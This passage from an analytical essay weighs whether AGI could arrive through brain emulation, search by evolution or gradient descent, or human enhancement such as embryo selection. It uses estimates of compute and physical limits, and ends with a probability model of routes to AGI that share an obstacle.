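One reason is that the wiring doesn't reliably show how signals travel. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an experiment that measured signals between 23,433 pairs of neurons by activating some with light and watching the others. The signals often differed from what the wiring predicted, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside the synapses. No simulation of the worm yet includes neuropeptides, the small proteins that carry many of these signals.

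The worm is good evidence that emulating a brain takes more than a wiring map and is harder than it sounds. But it isn't strong evidence of a permanent barrier, because people can measure the missing facts. Biologists could not control worm neurons with light until 2005, and Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation for any species. In 2023 a group of researchers proposed measuring how every neuron in the worm responds to its inputs. They expected this to take thousands of hours of experiments, which is a modest amount of work for a civilisation with thousands of years.

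### What fly models can do

Wiring seems to be more informative in flies. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues simulated more than 127,000 fly neurons, giving them all the same electrical properties and adjusting only the constant w. The model predicted which neurons drive feeding and grooming, and experiments confirmed most of the predictions.

*Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger model, with 172,433 neurons, that kept Shiu's published settings. The researchers first stimulated 15 pathways whose functions biologists already knew, and seven met the tests they had set in advance. For example, sugar sensors activated a neuron that helps extend the mouthparts, and bitter sensors suppressed the response. Some failures had clear causes. In real flies, the neuron that triggers an escape jump signals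 partly through an electrical connection that the map leaves out, and the pathway worked once the researchers added that connection by hand.

They then gave the network a simulated body and let 20 simulated flies look for 32 odour sources in nine arenas. The flies reached 95% of the sources. When the researchers shuffled the wiring but kept each neuron's number of connections, the flies reached only 18%, so the details of the real wiring mattered.

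This is impressive for a network that nobody had trained, but it is far from a copy of a fly. Minnick and colleagues wrote the rules that turned the leg neurons' activity into steps. Under those rules, the simulated fly turned away from the side that received stronger signals, whereas a real fly would turn towards it. Smells activated 68% of the neurons in a region involved in memory, compared with 5–10% in real flies, until the researchers greatly weakened one class of connections.

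After the release of the male fly connectome, people posted videos in which the fly's brain seemed to play computer games, including the rhythm game Beat Saber. Mineault explains that nobody has uploaded a fly. The creator of the Beat Saber demonstration had trained it so heavily on one track that it couldn't play others, and it made little use of what the fly saw.

### From flies to people

The human brain has about half a million times as many neurons as a fly's nervous system. Maps of mouse and human brains still cover only tiny samples.

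| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | What models do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worm | about 300 | All | Crawl and move towards a chemical |
| Fruit fly | about 170,000 | All, in both sexes | Reproduce some feeding, grooming and steering circuits and find odours in a simulated body |
| Mouse | about 70 million | 0.2% of the brain | Imitate pieces of the cortex, with partly estimated wiring |
| Human | about 86 billion | 0.00007% of the brain | Test whether computers can handle a network that large |

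The mouse sample is a cubic millimetre of the visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. The human sample is about the same size, but people have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. Teams are now working on 10 cubic millimetres of mouse brain, or 2–3% of the whole.

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of mapping a neuron fell from $16,500 for the original worm map to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 each, mapping the 86 billion neurons in a human brain with today's methods would cost $8.6 trillion, and at the male fly team's pace, it would take about 23 million years of human labour. Human neurons are also bigger and harder to trace. But if the cost per neuron fell by the same factor again, the total would be about $52 billion, which a rich government could afford.

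Data storage and computing power look like similar problems, of the kind that centuries of engineering usually reduce. The images of a human brain would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, or at least two billion one-terabyte drives, though new methods can compress such images by up to 128 times. Zanichelli and colleagues also estimate that simulating a mouse neuron takes 0.3 to 4 million operations a second. If a human neuron needed the same, a whole brain would need at most about 3.4 × 10^17 operations a second, which the largest supercomputers already exceed. Memory and the movement of data between processors would be tighter limits, and hiring a supercomputer still costs more than hiring a translator.

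### Which obstacles might last?

The most worrying obstacle is that researchers may never be able to record most of the neurons in a living human brain. The best recordings in mice cover about a million neurons, or roughly 1% of the mouse brain, and physical limits may prevent anyone from recording every neuron. Mapping a dead brain is easier because researchers can work on the preserved tissue for years.

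Researchers would therefore have to infer how neurons behave from their structure. One promising method, expansion microscopy, swells preserved tissue so that light microscopes can show its synapses along with labelled proteins. Zanichelli and colleagues suggest learning the link between structure and behaviour in small animals, where researchers can measure both, and then applying it to larger brains. Nobody knows whether this will work. Mineault notes that wiring determines much of what a fly's brain does, while learning matters more in the mammalian cortex. A surgeon's skills, for example, may depend on fine differences in synapse strength that are hard to read from dead tissue.

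Nobody knows how much detail is necessary either. Hormones, supporting cells and chemicals that drift between neurons might all matter.

But AGI doesn't require a faithful copy of any person. Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish an emulation, which reproduces a brain's internal workings, from a simulation, which only has to match its outputs. A language model trained on someone's diary might imitate their style but invent an answer about a childhood memory that the diary left out. A simulation of an accountant with this flaw would preserve the person badly, but it could still do the accounts.

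Training can also fill gaps in a map. In 2024 Janne Lappalainen and colleagues built a model of about 45,000 neurons in the fly's visual system and adjusted the unknown properties until the model could detect motion in film clips. It then reproduced known features of real fly neurons. In a new Stanford project, scientists plan to train a "digital twin" of the human brain on data they will collect over five years. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) notes that questions remain about whether this is feasible or useful.

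Copying a brain still takes some understanding. If the first emulated human brain produced only something like a seizure, its builders would have to work out what was missing. The fly researchers knew that their model responded too strongly to smells because biologists had measured real flies, but comparable measurements of a whole human brain may never exist. The builders could practise on smaller animals and compare how emulated and real people behave. But if nobody ever worked out how brains think, they might take a very long time to find the errors.

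So the two routes could easily fail together. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance that people ever develop a theory good enough to design AGI, and a 40% chance that copying a brain would work if they don't. The chance that at least one route works is then 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 70%. If copying could not work without the theory, the chance would be 50%.

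## Could AGI be found by search, without understanding it?

Evolution produced human intelligence without a theory of intelligence or a brain to copy. Animals varied, some left more offspring than others, and about 600 million years after the first nervous systems, humans could do calculus. So even if nobody ever works out how brains think or manages to emulate one, engineers might reach AGI by trying a huge number of designs and keeping those that work best.

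### The argument from evolution

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, quote a short version of this argument from Chalmers:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence, mechanically and without miracles.
2. If evolution can do that, we can probably produce human-level AI before long.
3. So we can probably produce human-level AI before long.

Hardly any scientist doubts the first premise. One defence of the second is that a problem can't be extremely hard if a blind process solved it, so clever engineers should be able to solve it somehow. Another is that engineers could run something like evolution on computers. Both defences are easier when the question is whether AGI will ever be developed, because we can drop "before long" from the second premise.

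Engineers would also have some advantages over evolution. Natural selection favours intelligence only when it helps an animal produce more offspring. A bigger brain uses more energy and takes longer to mature, which makes it a net disadvantage for an animal that will probably be eaten within a year. Much of the selection on Earth acted on other traits, such as immune defences and parasites' ways of evading them. Engineers could select for intelligence directly, using tests that get harder in small steps, and could avoid repeating changes that have always been fatal.

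### Was human intelligence a fluke?

Both defences assume that evolution didn't need extraordinary luck. Shulman and Bostrom ask us to imagine that human-level intelligence evolves on only one in 10^1000 planets with life. The people on such a planet would still see that evolution had produced them, just as we do. Every observer lives on a planet where intelligence evolved, so we can't estimate the odds of that from our own case. This observation selection effect also weakens Guerzhoy's argument that, because intelligence has already arisen here, producing it is unlikely to be intractable.

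Philosophers disagree about how to reason in this situation. Suppose God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails, each in a separate room. You wake up in one of the rooms. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were picked at random from the people who exist, so the chance of tails stays at 50%. Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), you also treat your existence as evidence for theories with more people in them, so tails becomes a hundred times as likely as heads.

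Under SIA, our existence is overwhelming evidence that intelligence evolves fairly easily, because there would then be vastly more people like us. In the example above, it favours easy evolution by a factor of about 10^1000. But SIA also implies that if we give even a tiny chance to a universe with infinitely many people like us, we should be certain that we live in one. That is hard to trust, because it is such a strong conclusion from so little evidence. Under SSA, the bare fact that we evolved is no evidence of how easy it was, so we have to look at the details of how we evolved.

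### Octopuses, crows and the age of the Earth

Any observers will find that intelligence evolved among their own ancestors, so the most useful evidence comes from other branches of the family tree, where it needn't have evolved. On Earth it did, to some extent. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike animal that lived at least 560 million years ago and had an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses have since evolved good memories and the use of tools. A crow named Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that evolving a brain like a crow's from a very simple nervous system probably isn't exceedingly hard, at least on a planet like ours.

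This leaves room for luck before that common ancestor. Nervous systems like ours seem to have evolved only once, and the wormlike animal may have had some obscure feature that made clever descendants possible. Luck may also have played a part between the crow's level and ours, since no other living species has reached human intelligence. But the first species to get there tends to take over, and humans may have helped wipe out their closest rivals, so we might be the only one even if that last step was easy. A crow's kind of intelligence may also not lead to ours, just as chess programs did not lead to general intelligence.

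The age of the Earth gives another clue. The physicist Brandon Carter and the economist Robin Hanson considered what would happen if intelligence required n "hard steps" in sequence, each of which would normally take longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing all of them by time t is then roughly proportional to tⁿ. Evolution took about 4.5 billion years to produce us, and the Earth probably had about 1.1 billion habitable years left. Of the planets that complete the steps in time, the share that finish as early as ours did is

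(4.5/5.6)ⁿ

This probability is about one in five for seven hard steps, which is unremarkable, but about one in three billion for a hundred. So a handful of extraordinarily lucky events could have led to us, but probably not hundreds. Under the model, it is also very unlikely that more than one of them happened in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees.

How much evolution's luck matters for AGI depends on which step was lucky. If the hard step was the origin of life or of complex cells, engineers can ignore it, because they already have chips and electricity. A step that was hard for evolution may also be easy for people, who have built radios though no animal has evolved one. The concern is that the lucky step was in the design of brains themselves. The evidence from octopuses and crows makes that less likely but doesn't rule it out.

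### Training is a search

Engineers already make most AI systems by searching. The behaviour of a neural network depends on its weights, the strengths of its connections. Training usually starts with random weights and then repeats these steps, often millions of times:

1. Run the network on some examples and calculate its loss, a number that measures how badly it did.
2. Work out, for every weight, whether raising it slightly would increase or reduce the loss, and by how much.
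3. Move every weight a little in the direction that reduces the loss.

In symbols, if w stands for all the weights and L for the loss, each round replaces w with

w − η∇L(w)

where ∇L, the gradient, lists the effects found in step 2, and η sets the size of the move. Researchers call this gradient descent.

Gradient descent is a much better-informed search than evolution, which makes random changes and keeps those that survive. Measuring how each of a billion weights affects the loss by changing them one at a time would take a billion runs of the network. Calculating the gradient gives all billion effects with about as much computation as three runs.

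The builders choose the network's general design, the examples and the loss, but they don't write the procedure it ends up following. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) describes training as a way to turn computing and data into "software you wouldn't otherwise know how to make". On its *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the AI company Anthropic says of large language models that "nobody really knows how they work internally".

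For years, the main aim of Anthropic's interpretability team was to understand fully how neural networks work by breaking them down into parts that people can make sense of. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that over the past year the team has moved towards work that could help with safety within about 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar change at Google DeepMind. These teams can read every weight and record every signal, which neuroscientists can't do with a brain, yet they still don't fully understand systems that their own companies built. This makes a quick theory of the brain seem less likely, but it also shows that engineers can build very capable software without such a theory, whether or not such software ever amounts to AGI.

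Search can fail too. Gradient descent needs a loss that falls gradually as the network gets closer to what its builders want, and Deutsch would say that nobody knows how to write one for creativity. Gradient descent can also get stuck on a design that no small change improves. Evolution has the same weakness, but people can notice this and start again with a different design.

These problems differ from the ones that would defeat a theory of the brain or an attempt to copy the brain, so search adds a partly independent route. In the last section's example, theory and copying together had a 70% chance of success. If search would succeed in half the cases where both fail, the total rises to 85%. How often it would succeed depends partly on how much computing it needs.

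### How much computing does a brain do?

Carlsmith estimated how many arithmetic operations (such as adding or multiplying two numbers) a computer would need to perform each second to do what a brain does. His main method was to count signals. A brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and each passes on 0.1 to 2 signals a second, which makes roughly 10^13 to 10^15 signals a second. If imitating the effect of one signal takes 1 to 100 operations, the total is 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second.

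Carlsmith considers that range plausible and thinks 10^15 is more likely than not to be enough. He gives less than a 10% chance that the task requires more than 10^21. One reason is Landauer's principle, which says that erasing one bit of information uses at least

kT ln 2

of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At body temperature this is about 3 × 10^-21 joules, so a brain that runs on 20 watts can't erase more than about 7 × 10^21 bits a second.

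Nvidia's H100 chip, introduced in 2022, does about 10^15 operations a second, so speed may not be the main obstacle to running a human-level mind. Finding the right software is harder, and could take far more computing than running it.

The lowest estimate for the search is based on human development. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) estimates that a brain performs 10^24 operations before reaching peak productivity, based on 10^15 operations a second for a billion seconds, or about 32 years. Training the language model Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 operations, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing. That is 500 times Cotra's figure. But babies start with a brain already shaped by evolution, so a fairer comparison might have to include some of the computation involved in evolution.

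### Running evolution again

Cotra also estimated how much computing all the animals in our evolutionary history did with their nervous systems. The earliest neurons appeared about 600 million years ago, or 1.9 × 10^16 seconds. Most animals since then have been tiny, so she assumes 10^21 of them alive at any time, each doing about as much as a nematode worm, or 10^4 operations a second. The total is

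1.9 × 10^16 × 10^21 × 10^4 ≈ 2 × 10^41

which she rounds to 10^41.

Shulman and Bostrom's figures are mostly higher. They assume 10^25 neurons running for a billion years, with each neuron needing between 1 and 10^10 operations a second, depending on how much detail matters. The total is roughly 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^51 operations. (They give the speed needed to finish in one year, and their lowest figure, 10^31 operations a second, should be about 10^34 on their own assumptions.) Cotra's number is close to the low end of this range.

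In late 2025 the world had AI chips equivalent to more than 15 million H100s, according to the *AI Compute Growth Simulator*, a website based on Epoch AI's data. Epoch AI finds that the capacity added each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If the total has grown at the same rate, it is now equivalent to about 50 million H100s, or 5 × 10^22 operations a second. The table shows what would happen if all of this capacity were used only for the search.

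| Growth in computing | Operations in 1,000 years | Time to reach 10^41 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.6 × 10^33 | 63 billion years |
| 2% a year | 3 × 10^40 | about 1,060 years |
| 2.5-fold a year | 10^428, which is physically impossible | about 27 years |

Today's computers would never find AGI by search, but modest growth in computing power, such as 2% a year, would be enough within the thousands of years we assume civilisation has. The world economy has grown faster than that in recent decades.

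The table assumes a search no more efficient than evolution. Shulman and Bostrom think engineers could cut the computation by many orders of magnitude, but say the reduction could be 5, 10 or 25 orders "for aught we know". A reduction of 5 orders would leave 10^36 operations, which would be within reach in less than 500 years if computing grew by 2% a year. A reduction of 10 would leave 10^31, or about six years of work for the chips that exist now. Cotra doubts that evolution is the best guide and prefers to extrapolate from existing neural networks. Her middle estimates by that method range from about 10^31 to 10^38 operations, depending on how long the network must act before it receives feedback on its performance.

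The search could take more computation than these totals suggest, for two reasons. First, the totals leave out the computation needed to simulate the animals' bodies and surroundings. Simulating every atom of the environment would be infeasible, but Shulman and Bostrom think an artificial environment designed to reward reasoning would probably work better. Second, the evolution of human intelligence may have depended on luck, as discussed above. If brains like ours evolve on only one planet in a million, a faithful rerun would need about a million attempts, or 10^47 operations.

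### What the laws of physics allow

Growth of 2.5-fold a year can't last long, and even 2% a year eventually runs into physical limits, most obviously on energy. Sunlight delivers about 1.7 × 10^17 watts to the Earth. AI computing uses tens of gigawatts, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. At 30 gigawatts, the Earth receives almost six million times as much power as AI now uses.

Today's chips would need all of that sunlight for about 11,000 years to do 10^41 operations. Rerunning evolution on Earth therefore requires better chips as well as more of them. Chips would have to become about 20,000 times as efficient to finish in 1,060 years with 2% growth while using no more than 1% of the sunlight.

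Landauer's principle allows that. It sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit, and one operation in an ordinary chip erases many bits. If we assume a thousand, the minimum at room temperature is about 3 × 10^-18 joules per operation. Today's chips use about 200,000 times as much. At the minimum, all the sunlight reaching Earth would power 6 × 10^34 operations a second, enough to complete 10^41 operations in under three weeks. With 1% of the sunlight, that would take about five years.

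Nobody knows whether engineers can get close to this limit. They might get below it, since the principle applies only to erasing information and some computer designs avoid most erasure. They could also get more energy by collecting sunlight in space, since the Sun gives off about two billion times as much energy as the Earth receives.

But the limit does rule out some searches. Even if they used all the sunlight reaching Earth and ran at the Landauer minimum, computers on Earth could do only about 10^46 operations in 5,000 years. That is far too few for the most detailed rerun of evolution in Shulman and Bostrom's range, and ten times too few if brains like ours evolve on only one planet in a million. If intelligence was that unlikely to evolve, a long future wouldn't be enough by itself, and engineers would have to search much better than evolution did.

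### Dettmers's case against AGI

The computer scientist Tim Dettmers, known for finding ways to run AI on less hardware, thinks physical limits will prevent AGI. His argument in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (Dettmers, 2025) starts from the fact that calculating takes little time and energy, while moving data takes a lot. Smaller transistors make arithmetic faster and more efficient, but the numbers still have to travel from memory, and the bigger the memory is, the further away most of it must be. He says that a manufacturer could easily make a chip that does 10^19 operations a second, but that no memory could supply it with numbers fast enough.

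Dettmers argues that GPUs, the chips used for most AI, stopped getting meaningfully better for their price in about 2018. Since then, manufacturers have relied on improvements they can make only once, such as storing each number in 16 binary digits, then 8, then 4. He also argues that steady progress in any field needs exponentially growing resources. Better chips used to provide that growth, but now it can come only from spending more money. In December 2025 he concluded that there were "maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling left".

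He may be right about GPUs. Epoch AI's figure of 2.5-fold growth doesn't refute him, because it measures how much computing power companies add, and they can add more by spending more. Dan Fu, who debated him on the podcast episode *The End of GPU Scaling?*, replied that AI developers don't yet make full use of the chips they have, and that doing so would help for a while.

Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Dettmers says true AGI must also do physical work, and one of his main reasons for doubting it is that robot training data is expensive to collect. AGI as defined here only has to do cognitive work.

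The bigger problem is that a limit reached in 2027 doesn't imply failure by the year 5000. Even if chips never improved again and people only replaced the ones that wore out, over a thousand years the chips could do about three million times as many operations as it took to train Grok 4. Dettmers's rule about exponential resources doesn't mean that progress stops, either. An economy that grows by 2% a year supplies exponentially growing resources, becoming ten times as large about every 116 years. If each tenfold increase in computing produces one more step of progress, today's chips could take us nearly seven more steps before they used all the sunlight reaching Earth, and chips at the Landauer minimum could take us twelve. Seven steps might not be enough, but showing that would require an estimate of how far away AGI is, which Dettmers's rule doesn't provide.

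If hardware permanently stopped improving, AGI could still be too expensive to run, depending on how much computing a human-level mind needs. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for 10^15 operations a second on H100s costs about 7 cents an hour. For 10^17 it costs about $7 an hour, and for 10^21 about $70,000, not including the chips. The last figure would rule out AGI on this hardware, because human translators charge less than that, but Carlsmith gives less than a 10% chance that a mind needs so much computing. His estimates count only arithmetic, so moving data could make the actual cost higher, as Dettmers would point out.

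Dettmers's claims are also mostly about silicon. In a forum comment, he wrote that the brain packs computation far more densely than any classical computer we will ever be able to design, and that a silicon copy of its structure would overheat. A reader of his essay objected that the argument doesn't cover analogue hardware such as memristors, components that can store a number and calculate with it in the same place. These would avoid much of the data movement that worries him. Nobody has built enough of them to match a brain, but we have no reason to think that GPUs are the last kind of computer anyone will invent.

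The brain's low energy use is evidence against a permanent limit. A commenter on *Why the technological singularity by AGI may never happen* pointed out that training an extremely intelligent human takes at most about 3 megawatt-hours, which is what a 20-watt brain uses in 17 years. At the same electricity price, that would cost about $300. Engineers may need centuries to build hardware nearly as efficient, and they may have to use something other than silicon.

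## Could enhanced humans succeed where we fail?

Every route to AGI discussed so far depends on people about as clever as we are. If they can't work out how brains think, copy a brain or find a good enough search method, cleverer, enhanced descendants might still build AGI, though they wouldn't count as AGI themselves.

A commenter in *SRG 4*, an online discussion of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, argued that improving people is itself intellectual work, so a person who far surpassed everyone else at such work could produce even better people, who could then do the same. Another commenter replied that an ultraintelligent wasp might far outdo every other wasp and still be unable to invent a simple computer. Whether enhancement would be enough depends on how much cleverer people can become and on how far short of AGI we would otherwise fall.

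### Choosing among embryos

In IVF, doctors fertilise several eggs in a laboratory and transfer one or more of the embryos to the womb. A laboratory can read the DNA in a few cells from each embryo and calculate a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of thousands of genetic variants on a trait. Parents who want a cleverer child can choose the embryo with the highest score for intelligence. On average, compared with a random embryo, they gain

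E(n) × σ × r

Selecting the embryo with the highest genetic score for intelligence from n embryos gives an expected gain of E(n) × σ × r IQ points. E(n) is how far the best of n embryos lies above the average, in standard deviations. It is 1.16 for five embryos, 1.54 for ten and 3.24 for a thousand. σ is the genetic spread among siblings in IQ points, and r is the accuracy of the score, which is 1 if the score predicts perfectly.

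IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points. If genes explain half of the variation in IQ, and half of that genetic variation occurs among siblings, then σ = 15 × √(0.5 × 0.5) = 7.5 points. Shulman and Bostrom also used 7.5 in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014). They simulated ten million couples and found an average gain of 11.5 points for the best of ten embryos, according to *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post about their work. For a perfect score, the formula also gives 1.54 × 7.5 × 1, or about 11.5 points.

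### What real scores deliver

Real polygenic scores are far from perfect. In *Screening human embryos for polygenic traits has limited utility*, Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019) used a score that explained 4.3% of the variation in IQ. They estimated a gain of about 3 IQ points from choosing among ten embryos, and 2.5 from choosing among five, the typical number in an IVF cycle.

In September 2026 the American company Nucleus Genomics presented a genetic score that it says explains about 19% of the variation in IQ. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* reports the company's estimate that the best and worst of ten embryos would differ by 14.3 points. But parents would gain only about 7.2 points, half of that difference, because without the test they would have got an average embryo, not the worst one.

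*Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a sceptical blog post, argues from a study of siblings that even the best score based on common variants would explain only 14%. The table applies the formula to each of these figures, assuming that genes explain half of the variation in IQ.

| Score | Variation in IQ explained | Accuracy (r) | Gain, best of 5 | Gain, best of 10 |
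| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Karavani and colleagues, 2019 | 4.3% | 0.29 | 2.6 points | 3.4 points |
| The sceptical post's upper limit | 14% | 0.53 | 4.6 points | 6.1 points |
| Nucleus, 2026 | 19% | 0.62 | 5.4 points | 7.1 points |
| Perfect | 50% | 1 | 8.7 points | 11.5 points |

The limit of 14% may be too low, because noisy IQ tests make the genetic effect look smaller than it is. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a cost-benefit analysis of 2016–17 methods, estimates that common variants explain at least 33% of the variation in test scores, or 44% with better tests.

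Some published scores are less useful for choosing between siblings than they appear, though. Lin, Procopio and colleagues (2025), in *Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between Sibling Pairs*, studied 3,306 pairs of non-identical twins. Only about half of the scores' power to predict cognitive and educational traits came from differences within families. The rest came from differences between families, largely in social and economic status, which siblings share. Nucleus tested its score on siblings, which should avoid most of this problem, but nobody has yet followed children selected as embryos to adulthood. A US advertising watchdog concluded in September 2026 that the company hadn't shown it could tell which embryo would have the highest adult IQ. Nucleus said it would appeal.

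In practice, parents also lose some of the gain because the best embryo may not survive freezing or lead to a birth. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* models these losses for two groups of IVF patients and finds average gains of only 0.4 and 0.7 points. In theory, choosing among ten embryos with the best score available at the time would have given about 3 points.

More embryos would help, but with diminishing returns. Karavani and colleagues say that a thousand embryos would give only about 1.7 times the gain from ten, but that figure comes from an approximation, and the exact values of E(n) give 2.1 times. With a perfect polygenic score, choosing from a thousand embryos would raise the child's expected IQ by about 24 points.

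### Ten generations in five years

A civilisation with thousands of years could repeat the selection in every generation. In theory, using a perfect score to select the best of ten embryos in each of ten generations would add 115 IQ points in about 300 years, if both parents always came from selected families. The real gain would probably be smaller, because selection gradually uses up genetic variation, and a score based on today's people may become less accurate for people with very different combinations of genes. Nobody knows what an IQ of 215 would mean, either, since IQ compares people with others of their time.

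Shulman and Bostrom also considered a much faster method, iterated embryo selection. It has four steps:

1. Test a group of embryos and select the best.
2. Take stem cells from them and turn these into eggs and sperm, within six months or less.
3. Combine the eggs and sperm to make new embryos.
4. Repeat until the genetic changes are large.

Ten rounds would take about five years, without waiting for children to grow up between rounds. EA Forum's *iterated embryo selection* identifies the second step, turning stem cells into eggs and sperm, as the main technical obstacle. Researchers have bred healthy mice using eggs made from stem cells, but human cells are harder to work with. Even one round would help ordinary embryo selection by providing more embryos. The embryo-testing company Herasight therefore treats making human eggs and sperm from body cells as a priority, according to SynBioBeta's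 *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease*.

Repeated selection from a few donors would cause inbreeding, so the method needs many donors or must use part of the selection to remove harmful genes. The children would also be less closely related to the people raising them, which might put parents off. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* guesses that the first embryos could cost between $1 million and $100 million, and warns that a technique can work in animals without ever being used on people. For example, many people expected human cloning to happen long ago, but as far as anyone knows it never has.

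### Editing genes

Selection is limited to variants that the parents or donors already have, but gene editing could add others. *How to Make Superbabies*, an essay in favour of the idea, says that 300 edits, guided by data from a million people with known IQs, could give someone a greater predisposition to genius than anyone who has ever lived.

Gene editing may raise intelligence less than polygenic scores predict, because the scores rely on correlation. A variant may predict intelligence only because people usually inherit it together with another variant that has the real effect. The score can still help in choosing an embryo, but editing the first variant would do nothing. If 300 correct edits would add 60 IQ points, and only a third of the chosen variants have real effects, the gain falls to about 20.

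Edits can also damage other parts of the genome, and the risk grows with each edit. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui, who was later imprisoned, announced the first births from edited embryos. He had tried to change only one gene, to protect the children from HIV, and changing hundreds safely is much harder. Engineers might eventually avoid some of these problems by building whole chromosomes from scratch, but *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* puts the cost of a full genome at about $1 billion.

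It seems people could overcome these obstacles in a few centuries. Larger studies can separate causes from correlations, and animal breeders can test the methods first. It is less certain that the effects of hundreds of favourable variants in one person would keep adding up as the formula assumes.

### Brain implants

A brain-computer interface connects neurons to a machine. Some implants reduce the symptoms of Parkinson's disease, and others let paralysed people write or control a robot arm. In 2023 a Stanford team reported that a woman with motor neurone disease, who could no longer speak intelligibly, had communicated by trying to speak while electrodes recorded her brain activity. She managed 62 words a minute, compared with about 160 in ordinary conversation, and about one word in four was wrong.

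The company Neuralink first implanted its device in a person in January 2024 and had implanted it in 12 people by September 2025. The device has 1,024 electrodes, or one for every 84 million neurons in the brain.

More electrodes should make communication faster, but that is different from making someone more intelligent. The woman in the Stanford study already knew what she wanted to say, and her brain still sent signals for moving her mouth. The implant only had to get those signals past the damage. An implant that made her better at physics would have to improve her thinking, and nobody knows which signals would do that.

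*SRG 4* summarises Bostrom's reasons for doubting that implants will make people superintelligent. Surgery is risky, and our eyes and ears are already very good at getting information into the brain. The brain can absorb only so much, however fast the information arrives. People also could not simply download knowledge from each other, because each brain stores concepts in its own way.

Surgery will probably become safer over the centuries, but the other reasons could last. Perfect recall and fast arithmetic would be useful, but anyone with a phone already has most of the benefit. If an implant did the difficult thinking itself, its makers would already have built most of an AGI. Implants could still help indirectly by giving neuroscientists better recordings of living brains.

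Genetic enhancement could work even if nobody ever understands the brain, whereas an implant that improved thinking probably couldn't. Embryo selection needs only a score that predicts intelligence, not an explanation of how genes produce it. Breeders similarly improved cows long before anyone knew about DNA.

### Would cleverer people be clever enough?

A small rise in average intelligence would greatly increase the number of exceptionally intelligent people. If IQ follows a bell curve, about one person in 32,000 scores above 160, or some 250,000 of the world's eight billion people. Raising everyone's IQ by 15 points would increase that to nearly 11 million, about 43 times as many. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* suggests that probably no more than about 10% of Americans would ever use IVF. But even if only one child in ten gained 15 points, there would be about five times as many people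 above 160.

This arithmetic probably exaggerates the benefit. IQ scores rose by about three points a decade for much of the twentieth century. Over 70 years that is 21 points, which by the same calculation should have made people above the original 160 mark nearly 150 times as common. It is hard to believe that genius became 150 times as common. Part of the rise may have been in skills specific to the tests, and a genetic score based on the same tests might partly select for those skills too.

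Enhancement could produce more very clever people, or people cleverer than anyone before them. If AGI needs an idea that one person in a billion could have, more such people would find it sooner, but a civilisation with thousands of years might find it anyway. Enhancement raises the eventual probability of AGI more if the idea is beyond everyone who has ever lived. Iterated embryo selection or extensive editing would be much more likely than a single round of selection to produce people who could think of it.

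Greater intelligence also wouldn't overcome every obstacle. If a human-level mind needed more computing power than anyone could supply, cleverer engineers might prove this sooner, but they couldn't change it.

### Would people allow it?

The main objections to selecting for intelligence are ethical. The ethics committee of the American Society for Reproductive Medicine says in *Use of preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders (PGT-P)* (2026) that doctors should not use polygenic scores to choose traits, and that even screening for disease is not ready for clinics. The committee worries that selection could encourage discrimination against disabled people, and that parents might limit a child's choices to match a score. It also warns that genes often affect several traits, so selecting for one may change others. Wealthy families could gain most, and D'Agostino points out in *Optimized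 Offspring* (2026) that some are already buying a possible genetic advantage that others can't afford.

*The False Promise of Polygenetic Risk Scores and Genetic Screening* (Waters, Graham and colleagues, 2025), a report from the conservative Heritage Foundation, calls on Congress to intervene. It argues that screening undermines unconditional love between parents and children.

Many people seem willing to use embryo screening anyway. *Public treats risks for low intelligence and heart disease similarly* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which 61% of people were willing to screen embryos for non-medical traits. When asked in general terms, people favoured screening for disease over screening for traits like intelligence. But when 1,467 Americans had to choose between two embryos, they avoided a high risk of low IQ almost as strongly as a high risk of heart disease.

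These objections could easily delay enhancement for decades or keep it rare. They would prevent it permanently only if every rich society accepted them for thousands of years, which is possible but unlikely.

### When one obstacle blocks every route

According to *SRG 4*, Bostrom argued that having several paths to superintelligence should make us more confident of getting there, but a commenter objected that there "aren't really many paths, and they are not independent". The disagreement also matters for AGI.

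As calculated earlier, three independent routes to AGI with a 50% chance each give an 87.5% chance that at least one works. Now suppose there is a chance c that some common obstacle, such as an impossible demand for computing power, blocks all three, and that otherwise they are independent. To keep each route's overall chance at 50%, its chance when the obstacle is absent must be q = 0.5/(1 − c). The chance that at least one works is then

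(1 − c) × (1 − (1 − q)³)

| Chance of a common obstacle (c) | Each route's chance without it (q) | Chance that at least one works |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 50% | 87.5% |
| 10% | 56% | 82% |
| 20% | 62.5% | 76% |
| 30% | 71% | 68% |
| 40% | 83% | 60% |
| 50% | 100% | 50% |

Adding more routes can't raise the total probability above 1 − c, where c is the probability of an obstacle common to all of them. Someone who puts c at 20% should never put the total above 80%, even with a hundred routes.

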